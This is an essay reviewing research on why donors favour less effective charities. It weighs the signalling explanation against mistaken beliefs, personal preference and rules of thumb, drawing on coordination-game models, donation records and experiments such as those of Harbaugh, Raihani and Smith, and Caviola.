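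Hoffman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to charity, where the reward is praise. Suppose Anna and Ben each decide whether to praise a donor, and each prefers to do what the other does. In the paper's numerical example, each gets 4 if both praise or both stay silent. Someone who praises alone gets 0, and someone who stays silent while the other praises gets 2. If Anna thinks Ben will praise with probability *q*, praising is worth 4*q* to her and silence is worth 4 − 2*q*, so she should praise only if *q* is above two thirds.

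Now suppose Anna and Ben try to praise only donors whose gifts do at least 50 units of good. Each privately estimates how much good a gift does, and may be wrong by up to 10 units in either direction. If Anna's estimate is exactly 50, Ben's is as likely to be below 50 as above it. She therefore thinks there is only a 50% chance that he will praise the donor, so she stays silent. If all errors in the range are equally likely and she had no earlier opinion about the gift, she stays silent for any estimate up to about 53.7.

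Ben can see that Anna now needs an estimate of 53.7, so he needs about 57.3 to feel safe. Anna then needs 61. The standard keeps rising until neither of them praises anyone for effectiveness. If praising alone were less awkward, so that Anna needed less than a 50% chance that Ben would join her, the standard would instead fall until they praised everybody. Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues prove in *The Emergence of Categorical Norms* that no cut-off is stable in this kind of game, however small the errors, unless the required probability is exactly one half.

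Observers can agree more easily on whether somebody gave than on whether the gift was effective. Suppose one person in five gives, and each observer is wrong about it 5% of the time. If Anna thinks that someone gave, there is a 79% chance that Ben thinks so too, and she can safely praise them. If she thinks that the person did not give, there is only a 6% chance that Ben disagrees, and she can safely stay silent. A norm of praising givers can therefore survive even when a norm of praising effective givers can't. Over time, people who learn from praise, or who inherit feelings that earned praise in the past, would come to care about giving but not much about results.

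The mathematics is sound, but praise for donors may not work like this. The argument holds only if observers lose something when they are alone in praising a donor. A government that imposes sanctions alone may lose a lot, but Anna usually loses little by admiring a donor whom Ben ignores. Hoffman and colleagues also show that the problem disappears when an observer acts on her own, for example when she is choosing a partner. The rewards in Hanson's account are mostly friends, allies and spouses, whom people choose more or less individually, so the game supports his conclusion about results but not his account of what donors gain. Hoffman and colleagues reply that habits of judgement may carry over to such cases from situations where people do have to agree.

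A simpler explanation is that yes-or-no facts are easier to notice, remember and talk about. Hoffman and colleagues accept that this plays some role, but doubt that it can explain norms that survive careful thought when the stakes are high. The norm against chemical weapons, for instance, survived even though Franklin Roosevelt's military advisers argued that they would be more effective or humane than conventional weapons at Iwo Jima. Onlookers at a charity dinner have much less at stake and think much less carefully, so the simpler explanation may be enough to account for their reactions.

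If coordination is the obstacle, shared information should help. Hoffman and colleagues imagine a norm that Harvard students wear flip-flops only when a large public thermometer reads at least 95 degrees. Everyone can see the same number, so nobody has to guess what others think. A well-known list of recommended charities could do the same for effectiveness, because a charity is either on the list or not. Coarse grades could also work. With ten grades and errors of at most one grade, a cut-off is stable if the required probability is between one third and two thirds. A list would not make observers care about results, but if they still ignored results when everybody knew the list, difficulty agreeing could no longer be the explanation.

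### Does it matter whether donors know they are signalling?

None of this requires Anna, Ben or the donor to calculate anything. In *Hidden Games*, Hoffman and Yoeli explain that game theory applies as long as some process, such as natural selection or learning from other people, favours successful behaviour. They asked men with long fingernails why they grew them, and the men said that long nails were beautiful. The men were secretaries, teachers and mayors, whose indoor jobs carried some prestige and did not break their nails. Hoffman and Yoeli similarly attribute the sincere feelings of volunteers who build houses for Habitat for Humanity to the rewards of a good reputation.

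In his 2017 post *Authentic Signals*, Hanson goes further and asks why an economist should care whether signalling is conscious. Most economics papers explain what people do without saying whether they intend it, and nobody objects. Yet even his colleagues ask him to specify this when he writes about signalling. He suspects they ask because people disapprove of showing off on purpose.

The economist Bryan Caplan, whose book *The Case Against Education* attacks schooling as wasteful signalling, replied in *Consciousness is All-Important*. He argues that whether signalling is wasteful depends on people's conscious feelings. In the usual models, people dislike sending the signal, and their suffering is the main harm. If students loved every lecture, studying only to impress employers might be fine. Caplan concedes that some effort could still be wasted at the margin, since someone who loves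 a game may not love the last hour of it.

In the comments on Econlib, David Friedman objected that observers cannot trust a signal that is a pleasure to send. He added, however, that a signal can be pleasant for people who have the quality it is meant to show, as long as it is a burden for those who lack it. In the earlier $1,000 gift example, the kind person could enjoy giving so much that she ended up happier, while the cold person would still lose more by giving than the reputation is worth. Caplan is therefore correct that signalling can work without leaving the people who do it worse off.

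Caplan's argument is much stronger for schooling than for charity. A student who sits through a dull course bears most of the loss herself, but when a donor supports a guide-dog school instead of trachoma surgery, most of the loss falls on people who go blind. The donor's pleasure in the gift counts for something, but it does not make up for their lost sight. Buying a watch is closer to Caplan's case, because a buyer who loves his watch gets real value from it. But if he wears it to look richer than his neighbours, they lose the standing he gains, whether or not he enjoys the watch.

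Caplan also disputes the explanation itself. People often choose tasty food that they know is unhealthy, and have sex while taking care not to have children. He concludes that people often act out of hunger and desire rather than for nutrition and reproduction. Several readers answered that evolution can still explain why people have these desires. That seems right, but his examples show that a feeling can persist even when acting on it no longer serves the purpose that produced it.

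Hanson is right that one can explain giving without settling what donors consciously intend, but their intentions matter for testing the explanation. Anonymous gifts are much stronger evidence against deliberate praise-seeking than against sympathy that evolved because it earned praise. One commenter on *Authentic Signals* pointed out that the Amazon description of *The Elephant in the Brain* uses the phrase "ugly motives", which suggests a claim about what people want rather than what their feelings evolved to do. A claim about evolution is less useful for predicting how donors today would respond to a new audience or charity ranking.

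### Predictions that separate signalling from its rivals

Four kinds of evidence can help to distinguish the explanations.

| Evidence | If donors mainly want regard | If a rival explanation is correct |
|---|---|---|
| What observers praise | Observers reward something other than results | If people are only misinformed, observers should reward results once they know them |
| What visibility changes | An audience changes which charity donors choose, as well as how much they give | If donors follow personal preferences or rules of thumb, they should choose much the same charity in private |
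| Who benefits | People pay more attention to effectiveness when they or their families benefit | If comparing options is simply too difficult, people should neglect effectiveness for their families too |
| What information changes | Facts change giving most when the audience learns them as well | If donors are only misinformed, telling them the facts should be enough |

The first prediction is the most important test of the signalling account. In *The Psychology of Ineffective Altruism*, Johnson asks whether the gifts that do the most good also look the best to observers. Even if observers ignore results, that does not by itself show that donors are trying to please them, because observers are usually donors themselves and may share the same mistakes and preferences.

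How observers judge the amount given can also distinguish two versions of the account. If a gift is a costly signal, a larger sacrifice should earn more praise. Johnson argues that personal costs make good signals because they are visible, controllable and hard to fake. In the coordination game, however, observers should largely ignore both the size of a gift and its effectiveness when they cannot easily see them, because both are matters of degree.

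Studies of visibility need to measure which charities people choose as well as how much they give. If people give more to the same charities when they have an audience, this shows that they care about regard, but it does not explain why they choose ineffective charities. The donor with *v* = 1 and *w* = 2 would choose A in public and B in private, and an experiment can detect this only if it offers both charities.

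Hoffman and colleagues make the prediction about families because evolution favours helping relatives whether or not anybody praises it. If a mother carefully compares treatments for her daughter, inability cannot be the whole reason she doesn't compare charities. But she also cares far more about her daughter than about a stranger, and that would make her more careful even if reputation played no part in her giving. *Psychological barriers to effective altruism* lists parochialism, a preference for one's own group, as an evolved motive separate from status and conformity. A fair test would therefore have to account for how much people care about each beneficiary.

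Donors' responses to information don't settle whether they care about regard. *Many obstacles to effective giving* sets out the prediction that if ignorance explains ineffective giving, informing donors should make them give effectively. Its own hypothesis is that ignorance and preferences both play a role. A donor who values good and regard equally would also switch from A to B if she had thought that B did 2 units of good and learned that it did 100. Her switch would show that ignorance mattered, but it wouldn't rule out a concern for regard. If she keeps giving to A, she may want regard, or she may just like A.

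Comparing donors who learn the facts privately with donors whose audience learns them too would be more informative. Suppose a donor cares 20 times as much about a unit of regard as about a unit of good. If she alone learns that B does 100 units of good, she will still choose A. If her friends learn it too and their regard for a gift to B rises from 2 units to 9, she will choose B.

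## What records of real giving show

Unlike surveys, records of donations show what people did with their own money, but they seldom show what the same donors would have done without an audience or with better information about charities. A pattern in the records may therefore fit signalling and another explanation equally well.

### Where American donations go

Americans gave an estimated $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to an annual report by Indiana University researchers that Giving USA announced in *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). Living individuals gave $394.2 billion of this, and the rest came from foundations, bequests and companies.

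| Recipient | Billions of dollars, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Religion | 151.58 |
| Human services | 99.50 |
| Education | 92.01 |
| Foundations | 79.05 |
| Public-society benefit | 72.06 |
| Health | 61.43 |
| International affairs | 33.02 |
| Arts, culture and humanities | 27.31 |
| Environment and animals | 24.57 |

These amounts add up to more than the total, partly because donors and charities may record the same gift in different years.

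About 5% of the money went to international affairs, the category that includes most overseas aid. The share that goes abroad is probably higher, because the religion category includes missionary societies, according to ECFA's *Study Finds Giving Exceeded $600 Billion in 2025*, and foundations will later spend some of their money in other countries. But even if the share were 10%, the other 90% would stay in a rich country, where it usually costs far more to save or improve a life.

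The breakdown is weak evidence of why people give. A churchgoer who puts $20 in the collection plate is partly paying to heat a building she uses every week. A gift counted in the $61 billion for health could pay for a hospital wing or for malaria research.

### GiveWell's reply to Hanson

In December 2009, the charity evaluator GiveWell responded to Hanson's criticism of gifts like Alex Grass's hospital building. It wrote that much of the nonprofit sector "fits incredibly better" with wasteful signalling than with helping. It gave five reasons, which were impressions from its work rather than counts.

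Donors often prefer to give locally. People with money to spare tend to live in places that need help least, so GiveWell thought local giving made much more sense as a way to impress acquaintances than as a way to help. However, a donor may just care more about people near her. She can also visit a local shelter and see whether it does its job, which she can't easily do with a clinic in Ethiopia.

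GiveWell also noted that foundations generally try to exist for ever, and attributed this to their founders' wish for a legacy. It went too far in saying that this makes no sense for a foundation trying to do the most good. If $1 million earns 5% a year above inflation, it becomes $4.3 million in 30 years, so waiting would save more lives unless saving a life became more than 4.3 times as expensive. That justifies waiting but not keeping the money for ever, though founders may expect that there will always be people to help. Trustees and staff also have a reason to keep a foundation going, because their jobs depend on it.

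Another complaint was that donors and charities reject triage, which means deciding whom to help first when there is not enough for everyone. GiveWell thought that people who refuse to choose use charity to show which causes they find important. But many kind people find it repugnant to rank one sick child above another, and would feel the same even if nobody asked for their opinion.

GiveWell found that even "analytical hedge fund types" seemed to base their giving more on social events than on information. People who analyse companies for a living could analyse charities too, so lack of skill is not a good explanation. Signalling could explain their behaviour, but they may also go to a gala because they enjoy it, and give because a friend they trust asks them to. According to an article in Legal News (2019), a review of about 500 papers by René Bekkers and Pamala Wiepking found that people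 made more than 85% of donations because someone asked.

Jensen, Kassow and colleagues report that, in one university foundation's records, people who attend more events are also more likely to give. The events may not have caused the gifts, since loyal supporters are more likely both to attend and to give.

GiveWell argued that charities behave as though they serve donors rather than the people they are meant to help. This would happen even if every donor were sincere, because donors fund the charity and can stop giving, while a patient who gets poor treatment from a free clinic usually has nowhere else to go and no way to tell the donors.

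After these concessions, GiveWell said that the best answer to Hanson was its own list of top-rated charities, which had convincing evidence that they helped people, and that the sector's faults were therefore "no longer an excuse not to give". This is a good answer to someone who concludes from Hanson's argument that giving is pointless. It does not explain why most donors choose other charities, and in some ways it makes their behaviour more puzzling, because anyone can now look up a well-tested charity for free. In 2009, though, few donors had heard of GiveWell.

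### Gifts that just reach the next category

The economist William Harbaugh found stronger evidence that donors care about being seen to give. Many colleges and arts organisations publish lists that group donors by the size of their gift. Someone who gives between $500 and $999 might be listed as a "Patron", for example, and readers cannot tell a gift of $500 from one of $999. A donor who wants recognition therefore has a reason to give exactly $500.

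*What do donations buy?* (Harbaugh, 1998) examined gifts from the alumni of a prestigious American law school that had begun to report donations by category. Harbaugh compared the share of gifts at each of the 15 most common amounts in the year before the change with the share in a period two years after it. The share rose at every amount that had become a category minimum and fell at all but one of the others. An earlier version of the paper, *What Do Gifts Buy?* (Harbaugh, 1995), reports that 64% of all gifts were exactly at one of the eight minimums.

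A liking for round numbers could explain why many gifts are $500 or $1,000, but not why the pattern changed when the school changed its lists. Harbaugh explains the pattern by saying that donors get both warm glow and prestige, which he defines as the benefit of having the amount of a gift publicly known. A dollar above the minimum still adds to warm glow but brings no more prestige. If few donors give more than the minimum, prestige probably matters a lot to them compared with warm glow.

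Listing donors by category can raise some gifts and lower others, compared with printing exact amounts. Suppose a school lists donors as Patrons once they give $500. A donor who would give $300 in private and $400 if the school printed exact amounts may give $500 to become a Patron. Another donor, who would give $450 in private and $600 if exact amounts were printed, now gives $500 because the extra $100 wouldn't move him to a higher category. In Harbaugh's simulations, well-chosen categories raised about 15% more than printing exact amounts.

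Donors might also take a published minimum as a suggestion of what a respectable gift is. Li and Riyanto (2009), in *Category Reporting in Charitable Giving*, tried to separate the two effects in a laboratory at Fudan University in China. They let 141 students each divide 20 yuan between themselves and a charity for poorer students at the university. In some versions, anyone who gave a certain minimum became a "star donor". They either announced the star donors to the room or told each of them privately.

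| Minimum for star status (yuan) | Most common gift if announced | Most common gift if private | Average gift if announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 6.60 |
| 8 | 8 | 10 | 7.48 |
| 12 | 12 | 10 | 8.21 |
| 16 | No clear favourite | 0 or 5 | 8.92 |

The results support both explanations. With a minimum of 5 yuan, gifts clustered at that amount even when nobody else would find out, so students seem to have taken it as a suggestion. With a minimum of 8 yuan, gifts clustered at the minimum only when the experimenters announced the star donors. The difference at 8 yuan was on the edge of statistical significance, and the difference at 12 yuan could easily be chance.

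However, star status did not raise more money. Students gave 9.17 yuan on average when there were no categories or announcements, more than in any of the announced versions, although only the drop at the 5-yuan minimum was statistically significant. Many students who would have given 10 yuan apparently gave 5 or 8 once that was enough to earn the title. Real alumni may respond differently, since classmates they have known for years will read the list. Li and Riyanto cite a second study by Harbaugh, of gifts by 146 lawyers to their old law school, which found that categories could increase donations.

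Few donors to institutions like these choose to be anonymous. AcaWiki's *A Signaling Explanation for Charity*, a summary of a 1996 paper by Amihai Glazer and Kai Konrad, reports that only 29 of 2,240 gifts to a Pittsburgh orchestra were anonymous. Glazer and Konrad take this as a sign that donors want to display their wealth. But a donor who doesn't care whether a gift is anonymous has no reason to ask for anonymity. Anonymous giving is also much more common on some websites, including GoFundMe. *Examining charitable giving in real-world online donations* found that 21% of donations there were anonymous.

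### Men's gifts on marathon fundraising pages

Nichola Raihani and Sarah Smith (2015), in *Competitive helping in online giving*, studied fundraising pages from the 2014 London Marathon, on which runners collected money for charity, mostly from people they knew. Each page listed earlier gifts in order, with the donors' names unless they had hidden them. Raihani and Smith asked 1,189 people in an online survey to rate the runners' photographs for attractiveness, and got usable ratings for 2,561 pages. The average gift was about £30.

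They then looked for large gifts, which they defined as more than £50 and at least twice the page's average so far. They could identify the donor's sex for 668 of these, 420 from men and 248 from women. For each one, they compared later gifts from donors of one sex with earlier gifts from the same sex on the same page.

After a large gift, men usually gave £9.61 more than earlier men had given. When the large gift came from another man and the runner was a woman in the most attractive quarter, they gave a further £28.35, for a total increase of about £38. Women did not respond this way when other women made large gifts on attractive men's pages.

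Donors may use earlier gifts as a guide to what is normal, which would explain the ordinary response of about £10 without competition. The Conversation's *Attractive fundraisers and alpha male donors spur bidding wars* reports that small gifts pull later ones down. If everyone has given about £30, one gift of £10 brings the average of later gifts closer to £20. UK Fundraising's *Research confirms online donors are influenced by how much others have given* describes an earlier study of 300,000 donations to runners in the 2010 marathon, which also found that donors were influenced by how much others had given.

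The further £28 is harder to explain this way, and it is the most direct sign in these records that the audience matters. But it comes from a small part of the data. If half the runners were women and men's large gifts were spread evenly across the pages, only about 50 of the 420 would have been on the pages of attractive women. With a standard error of £7.75, the true extra response could plausibly be anywhere from about £13 to £44. Raihani and Smith could infer the sex of only 46% of donors from their names. The lack of an effect among women may not be general, since *Kill them with kindness* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that women compete through generosity too.

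The runner had already chosen the charity, so the men's competition could change only how much they gave. The competition did some good if the men would otherwise have spent the extra £28 on drinks, but did harm if it replaced a gift to a better charity. The fundraising pages don't record the donors' other gifts, so they can't show whether that happened.

### A health scheme that looked better than it worked

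*Scaling Charitable Incentives* (Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa, 2025) compares the results of a policy with public opinion of it. Many Japanese companies and local governments encourage people to walk more by rewarding them with money or a donation to charity. The researchers tested both rewards on 808 smartphone users for a week in February 2024. For every 1,000 steps, up to 12,000 a day, participants in one group earned 10 yen (about 7 cents) for themselves, and those in another earned the same amount for earthquake relief.

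Cash increased walking by 1,006 steps a day compared with a group that received no reward, from a starting level of about 5,700. Donations increased it by 170 steps, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. An effect of up to about 600 steps remains possible, but donations clearly did less than cash. In another group that could choose between the two rewards, 81% chose cash.

The researchers then asked 2,400 Japanese adults to rate an organisation after reading about its walking event. Local governments scored 5.38 out of 10 when they offered no reward. Cash raised this by 0.51 points and donations by 0.90, although the difference between the two was only weakly significant. Private companies gained about half a point from either reward.

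A local government that wanted public approval might therefore choose the reward that did less for walking, as the signalling account would predict. But Sasaki and colleagues also surveyed 1,200 local officials, and the results suggest that mistaken beliefs play a larger part. Officials overestimated how much people would walk under the donation scheme by about 1,000 steps a day, and 40% of them thought it would work better than cash. They also expected 55% of participants to choose donations, but only 19% had.

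The officials slightly underestimated how much the public would like the donation scheme. Their choices between hypothetical programmes implied that they would pay 2,404 yen per participant for a 20% increase in steps and 3,664 yen for a 20% improvement in health, but only 757 yen for a 20% improvement in the public's opinion of their organisation. Officials may not want to admit, even in a survey, how much they care about looking good. Taken at face value, though, their answers suggest that most would choose cash if they knew the results and walking was the main aim.

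The donations failed as a way to make people walk, but the money for earthquake relief was not wasted. A reader who preferred the donation scheme may have been thinking of the earthquake victims.

### Does concern for reputation move money to worse charities?

The law school's lists and the men's gifts on the marathon pages are good evidence that some donors care what others think of them. But both effects were on how much people gave to a particular cause. Neither study showed a donor choosing a less effective charity because others would think better of them for it.

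Harbaugh also observed that colleges and local arts organisations devote a lot of space to listing their donors. In the programme for the Pittsburgh Opera's 1994 *La Traviata*, lists of contributors filled 17 of the 39 non-advertising pages. National charities that raise small sums from strangers typically print no such lists, and their letters mainly describe a problem and how a donation would help. Harbaugh's explanation is that recognition is worth more when it reaches people the donor knows. A lawyer's gift to her old law school can impress fellow alumni who might send her clients, but few of them would hear about a gift to a distant clinic.

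If Harbaugh is right, donors' wish to be well regarded should draw money towards institutions whose supporters know each other, which are seldom where a dollar does the most good. Education and the arts together received $119 billion in 2025, more than three times as much as international affairs. But people also have other reasons to give to them. Graduates are often grateful to their universities, and operagoers want the opera to survive. Some parents hope that a gift will help their children get into a university, a motive that NBER's *Measuring the Motives for Charitable Giving* tried to measure in one university's records. Harbaugh also acknowledges that national charities may print fewer lists of donors because their donors care less about prestige.

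Suppose a graduate gives $1,000 to her law school under her own name and $1,000 to a malaria charity anonymously. Those two gifts would be much better evidence that wanting to be well regarded affects the choice of charity than any figure for total giving to education or overseas aid.

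## Mistaken beliefs, personal preferences and rules of thumb

A graduate may give to her old law school because she believes it does about as much good as a malaria charity, because she loves the place, or because she gives a little to everyone who asks. She could have any of these reasons without thinking about her classmates. Psychologists have tested these explanations in experiments where participants' friends and colleagues never learn what they chose. If people still give ineffectively in these experiments, a conscious wish to impress their friends is unlikely to be the reason, although habits they formed in front of others could still influence them.

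Most participants were Americans who do small online jobs for pay, and they usually divided imaginary money or money from the researchers. People may choose more carefully when the money is their own, or less carefully when a friend is waiting for an answer.

### How much donors think charities differ

Lucius Caviola, Stefan Schubert and four co-authors measured these beliefs in *Donors Vastly Underestimate Differences in Charities' Effectiveness* (2020). They asked 168 Americans to imagine that the most effective charity for the world's poorest people had $1,000, and to say how much an average charity would need to save as many lives. The median answer was $1,500, which makes the best charity 1.5 times as effective. Two other ways of asking gave ratios of 1.6 and 2, and Oxford students also said 2. The median answer from 45 experts was 100, the hundredfold figure mentioned earlier. The experts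 disagreed widely, and a quarter said 14 or less, but three quarters of the Americans said 4 or less.

The Americans also greatly underestimated the cost of saving a life. The median participant thought that the best charity could do it for $100 and an average one for $150, but even bednets cost about $5,000 per life saved. Someone with these beliefs has little reason to compare charities, since she expects $1,000 to save ten lives at the best charity and six or seven at an average one.

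A newer survey found a similar mistake. Happier Lives Institute's *The best charities to donate to* (2025) estimates that the world's five best charities do about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as a typical charity in a rich country such as Britain. People underestimated the gap by a factor of more than 300, which implies they thought the best charities were only about three times as good. The 1,000-fold estimate is the institute's own, and it covers a wider range of charities than the experts' figure of 100.

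Caviola's team suggests that donors may think of charities as if they were shops. Similar products rarely differ in price by more than half, because a shop that charged 100 times as much as its competitors would soon close. But an ineffective charity can survive for decades if donors don't move their money to better ones.

### What happens when researchers correct the mistake

In one experiment, Caviola's team told some participants that the best charities were 100 times as effective as average ones, and others that they were 1.5 times as effective. Each of the 236 participants then had $100 to give to one of five named charities, knowing that one was among the best and the other four were average. They could spend $50 of it to find out which charity was the effective one. In the 100-fold group, 60.0% paid to find out and 55.7% gave to the effective charity, compared with 14.8% and 12.4%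 in the other group.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this difference. Suppose that an average charity does one unit of good per dollar. If the best charity is 1.5 times as effective, paying for its name leaves $50, which does 75 units of good, while picking one of the five at random does 110 units on average. If it is 100 times as effective, paying leads to 5,000 units and guessing to 2,080. So the people in the 1.5-fold group who refused to pay were not being careless, because refusing did more good on average. The experiment shows that many people respond sensibly to a large difference in effectiveness when they can easily compare the price of information with its benefit. Caviola's team similarly warns that the task was fairly complex and may not resemble real giving.

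The same information had much less effect in some of the team's other tasks.

| What participants did with $100 | Told 1.5 times | Told 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the better of two charities instead of splitting it 60/40 | 38.0% | 55.6% |
| Average gift to the better charity when they could split freely | $65.42 | $70.35 |
| The same, in a second experiment | $48.60 | $50.50 |
| The same, after also hearing that most people believe the ratio is 1.5 | $42.50 | $63.70 |
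| Average gift to more effective arthritis research over cancer research | $53.01 | $48.95 |
| The same, after seeing how much health each split would save | $56.26 | $68.03 |

When participants could split the money freely, the 100-fold figure made no statistically significant difference unless the researchers also pointed out how surprising it was or spelled out what it meant for each split. The team doubts that the last result in the table is robust. Participants believed the figure, since the median estimate among those told "100" was later 100. Yet they still gave $30 or more to a charity they thought was a hundredth as effective. In another experiment, 518 people decided how much of a possible $100 voucher to give to a single charity. They gave more if the charity was one of the best, but no more when "best" meant 100 times the average than when it meant 1.5 times.

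*Pilot study results*, a report on a student's thesis project, also found no significant effect of the 100-fold figure on gifts or on interest in effective altruism. The study had only 44 participants, too few to rule out a useful effect. Those who learned the figure only at the end then increased their gifts to the effective charity more than those who had known it from the start, which suggests that the figure made some difference.

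### Charity as a matter of taste

Someone who knows which charity does more good may still prefer to support another one. In *Impediments to Effective Altruism*, Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018) asked 126 people how far various decisions should depend on personal feelings and values instead of objective measures. On a scale from 1 to 7, choosing a charity scored 4.85, about the same as choosing a restaurant (4.74). Art scored higher (5.68), while investments (3.74) and medical treatments (3.42) were much lower.

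They then asked 401 people to imagine either donating or investing $250 through a website that rated 18 options for effectiveness or financial return. The highest-rated option attracted 50.3% of the investors but only 32.2% of the donors. The donors were slightly more confident than the investors that their options could be rated objectively, so they did not think the ratings were meaningless. They also didn't claim to know significantly more about the subject. Donors' greater wish to choose something they personally cared about best explained the difference in how the two groups searched the website.

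Half of the investors also passed over the top-rated option, even though they were supposed to be making money for themselves, so some of the donors' failure to choose the top-rated charity had nothing to do with the choice being about charity. The two kinds of rating are also not quite alike, because every investor can use a dollar of profit, but a donor whose mother died of cancer may care more about cancer research than about housing, even if the housing charity has a better score.

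In a further experiment, 419 people in Britain imagined choosing between arthritis research (rated 92 out of 100), heart disease research (86) and cancer research (74). Some imagined themselves as private donors and others as the president of the medical centre that would spend the money. The presidents chose higher-rated research than the donors did, but the two groups made similar choices when they saw no ratings. People therefore seem able to use the ratings, but also seem to think that donors are freer than officials to ignore them.

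### Separating ignorance from preference

Caviola's team also tried to measure the effects of both ignorance and preference in another set of experiments, on the many obstacles to effective giving. The researchers gave 404 Americans six choices, such as between a local and a foreign health charity, or between disaster relief and work on a recurring disease. Half of the participants read an explanation of which option does more good. In a separate split, the researchers asked half of all participants where they would give, and the other half which option they thought was more effective.

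In all six choices, the explanation made people more likely to pick the better option, which suggests that ignorance was part of the problem. Preference seems to have played a part too, because people recognised the better option more often than they chose it. The explanation helped most with overhead and disaster relief, where many people had been mistaken. Preference mattered more when people chose between local and foreign charities, or between one identified victim and a larger number of unnamed ones. In a follow-up experiment, participants on average still preferred the local charity after learning that the foreign one would save more lives.

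The first experiment also provides some of the best evidence that donors do care about results. Participants rated how much they wanted their gifts to do the greatest good for the most people. A stronger wish to do good was associated with slightly worse choices among those who had read no explanation (a correlation of −0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but with much better choices among those who had read one (0.52). If people had said they wanted results only because it sounds good, their answers should not have predicted their choices so well once they had read the explanation.

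The team also asked 297 people which charity they would give $1,000 to, if they could choose any. None of the 141 who received no guidance named a charity that a panel of five experts considered highly effective. Of the 156 who first read about GiveWell and its recommendations, 40% named one. All five experts were involved in effective altruism, so the test partly measured agreement with that movement, but the difference between the groups was very large.

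Preference alone does not easily explain most of the remaining 60%. Only 8% of the people who read about GiveWell named a highly effective charity as the world's best and then gave to a less effective one. Another 52% named a less effective charity as the best and also gave to one, so they either didn't believe the information or didn't take it in. People also felt more attached to the charity they would give to than to the one they considered most effective. Some may have judged a charity effective because they already liked it, in which case their preference partly caused the mistaken belief.

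### Overhead, past costs and other rules of thumb

Comparing charities takes work, so donors may use shortcuts. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) repeated Jonathan Baron and Ewa Szymanska's 2011 experiments on these shortcuts. Chan and Feldman registered their plans in advance and recruited 1,403 Americans, about five times as many participants as in the original. Each participant took part in one of four studies and divided imaginary money between pairs of charities.

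Chan and Feldman measure the size of each effect with *d*, the distance between the average answer and a neutral one, divided by the standard deviation of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The neutral answer was usually an equal division, except in the tests of splitting, where it was giving everything to the more effective charity.

| Shortcut | Typical result | *d* |
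|---|---|---|
| Avoid overhead | 73–75% went to the charity that spent less on advertising, though both saved as many lives | 0.70 |
| Avoid high past costs | 60–70% went to the charity that had been cheaper so far, though new gifts would achieve the same at both | 0.59 |
| Favour one's own country | 61–65% went to children at home, though children abroad were equally needy | 0.52 |
| Split between two charities | 13–19% went to the charity that saved fewer lives | 0.63 |
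| Favour several projects over one | 31% went to the charity with several projects, though each was less likely to succeed | 1.18 |

The first three results are less damaging than they look, because they do not show that donors would accept fewer lives saved in return for lower overhead. The two charities in those tests were equally effective, so participants who used overhead to break the tie and gave everything to the charity with less of it did no less good.

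In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (2014), people who saw only one charity gave more if it had low overhead and was less effective than if it had high overhead and was more effective. People who saw both charities side by side preferred the more effective one. This is probably because 5% overhead sounds good on its own, while few people can tell whether $5,000 per life is cheap until they see another price. Donors usually read one appeal at a time, so they could care about saving lives and still reward low overhead. *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* (Habib, Hardisty and colleagues, 2024) found a similar reversal with fundraising targets. Donors who compared causes side by side gave more to the one furthest from its target, but this preference disappeared or reversed when donors considered each cause separately.

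In the splitting tests, giving to both charities did less good than giving only to the more effective one, but many participants seem not to have noticed. When Chan and Feldman asked for the right division, or the one that felt best, 32% of answers gave something to the less effective charity. When they asked which division would do the most good, 28% still did. Most of the splitting therefore looks like a mistake about what is effective, and fairness or taste seem to explain only a little of it. Chan and Feldman add that a few people who answered without reading could have inflated the effect, because any careless answer would count as splitting.

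They also tested the role of reputation by offering 706 of the participants a choice between a charity that published donors' names and amounts on its website and one that kept donors anonymous. On average, participants gave 65% of the money to the anonymous charity (*d* = 0.54), although Chan and Feldman had expected people to prefer publicity. One participant commented that "if you give for recognition, that is the wrong reason".

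This result counts against the idea that people openly seek publicity for their gifts. Chan and Feldman suggest that participants may have chosen anonymity to show that their motives were pure, and note that people might behave differently with real money. Some may also have disliked strangers and other fundraisers being able to look up what they gave. But if seeking publicity and avoiding it both count as signalling, neither choice could have counted against the signalling explanation.

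Other shortcuts depend on how a charity words its appeal. In *Ineffective Altruism*, Lewis and Small asked 389 people how much they would give to a mosquito-net charity, quoting prices from $1 to $10 a net. People gave less when nets were cheaper. A quarter gave exactly the price of one net and only 3% gave the price of two, apparently because one net felt like a complete good deed. In later experiments with real money, they removed the problem by stating how many items a fixed sum would buy, such as five nets for $10. The same facts in a different order changed the result, so unwillingness to help was not the problem there.

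Simler and Hanson argue that one person's story moves donors because donors want to show sympathy. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, which reports five experiments, casts some doubt on whether such stories increase giving. An identified victim reliably made people feel more but did not reliably make them give more. Donations did rise when the researchers first asked people what they would give to help one child and then asked about the whole group.

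### Splitting a gift with a favourite charity

Splitting does harm when it takes money from a donor's best option, but it can do good when she would otherwise give everything to a less effective favourite. Caviola and Greene (2023) made use of this in *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*. They asked people to name their favourite charity, then told them about a deworming charity that experts considered about 100 times as effective as typical ones. Participants could donate up to $100 or keep the money, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen person's decision.

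| Option | Chosen when splitting was not allowed | Chosen when splitting was allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the favourite | 82.3% | 45.6% |
| Half to each | – | 51.6% |
| Everything to the deworming charity | 17.7% | 2.7% |

The average gift to the deworming charity rose 76%, from $8.23 to $14.51, while total giving did not change significantly. When people could split their gift, far fewer gave everything to the more effective charity, but the many who moved half to it more than offset that loss. Participants who could choose any division typically gave it only a quarter.

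A general liking for variety does not fully explain this. In a second experiment, participants had to pair their favourite charity with one of three others, and the researchers varied which of the three they described as highly effective. Of the participants, 56% chose the one described as highly effective and 21% chose the one described as popular. Most people seem to care somewhat about results, but only after they have done something for the cause they love. In another experiment, Caviola and Greene offered to add money to people's gifts, at a higher rate if more of the gift went to the effective charity. This raised effective donations by a further 55%.

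Caviola and Greene built a website, Giving Multiplier, which lets donors split their gifts and adds matching funds. According to Harvard Gazette's *Nudging donors toward more effective giving* (2023), it raised $2.3 million in its first two years, with well over half going to the more effective charities. In the first 14 months, 73% of donors said they had never heard of the effective charity they supported. The site had no comparison group, and people who visit a site that promotes effective giving are probably unusually open to it. In *Giving Multiplier after 14 months*, Caviola and Greene explain that they chose to work with donors' preferences because brief arguments had shown little or no effect on most people.

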